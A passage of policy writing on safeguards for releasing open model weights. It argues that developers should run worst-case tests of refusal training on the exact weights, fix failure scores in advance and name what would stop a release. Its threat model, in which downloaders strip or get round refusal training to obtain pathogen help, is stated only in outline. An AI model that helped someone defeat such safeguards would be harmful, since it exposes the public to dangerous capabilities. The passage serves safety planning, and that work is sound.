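The plan also has to identify whom the safeguard binds. A contract can bind vetted partners, and a licence may influence a large hosting company. Against an anonymous downloader who intends harm, the developer has to rely on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities and on how hard it would be for him to add them.

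The company should then test the exact weights it will release. If the safeguard is refusal training, this means a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. The plan should state what resources the testers had and which scores would count as a failure, and the company should choose those scores before it sees the results. Outside evaluators should be able to check the results.

Finally, the developer has to specify in its plan what would stop the release. Z.ai announced an approximate date in advance, and coverage of the launch mentions no test result that would have cancelled it. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights once its safety evaluations were complete, but a model can fail a completed evaluation. The refusal-only model's company could commit to keeping the weights private if testers, working within a stated budget, can use them to get expert help with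 a pathogen. It should name someone with the authority to enforce that decision, and say whether it would then retrain the model, publish a weaker one or keep offering the original only as a hosted service.
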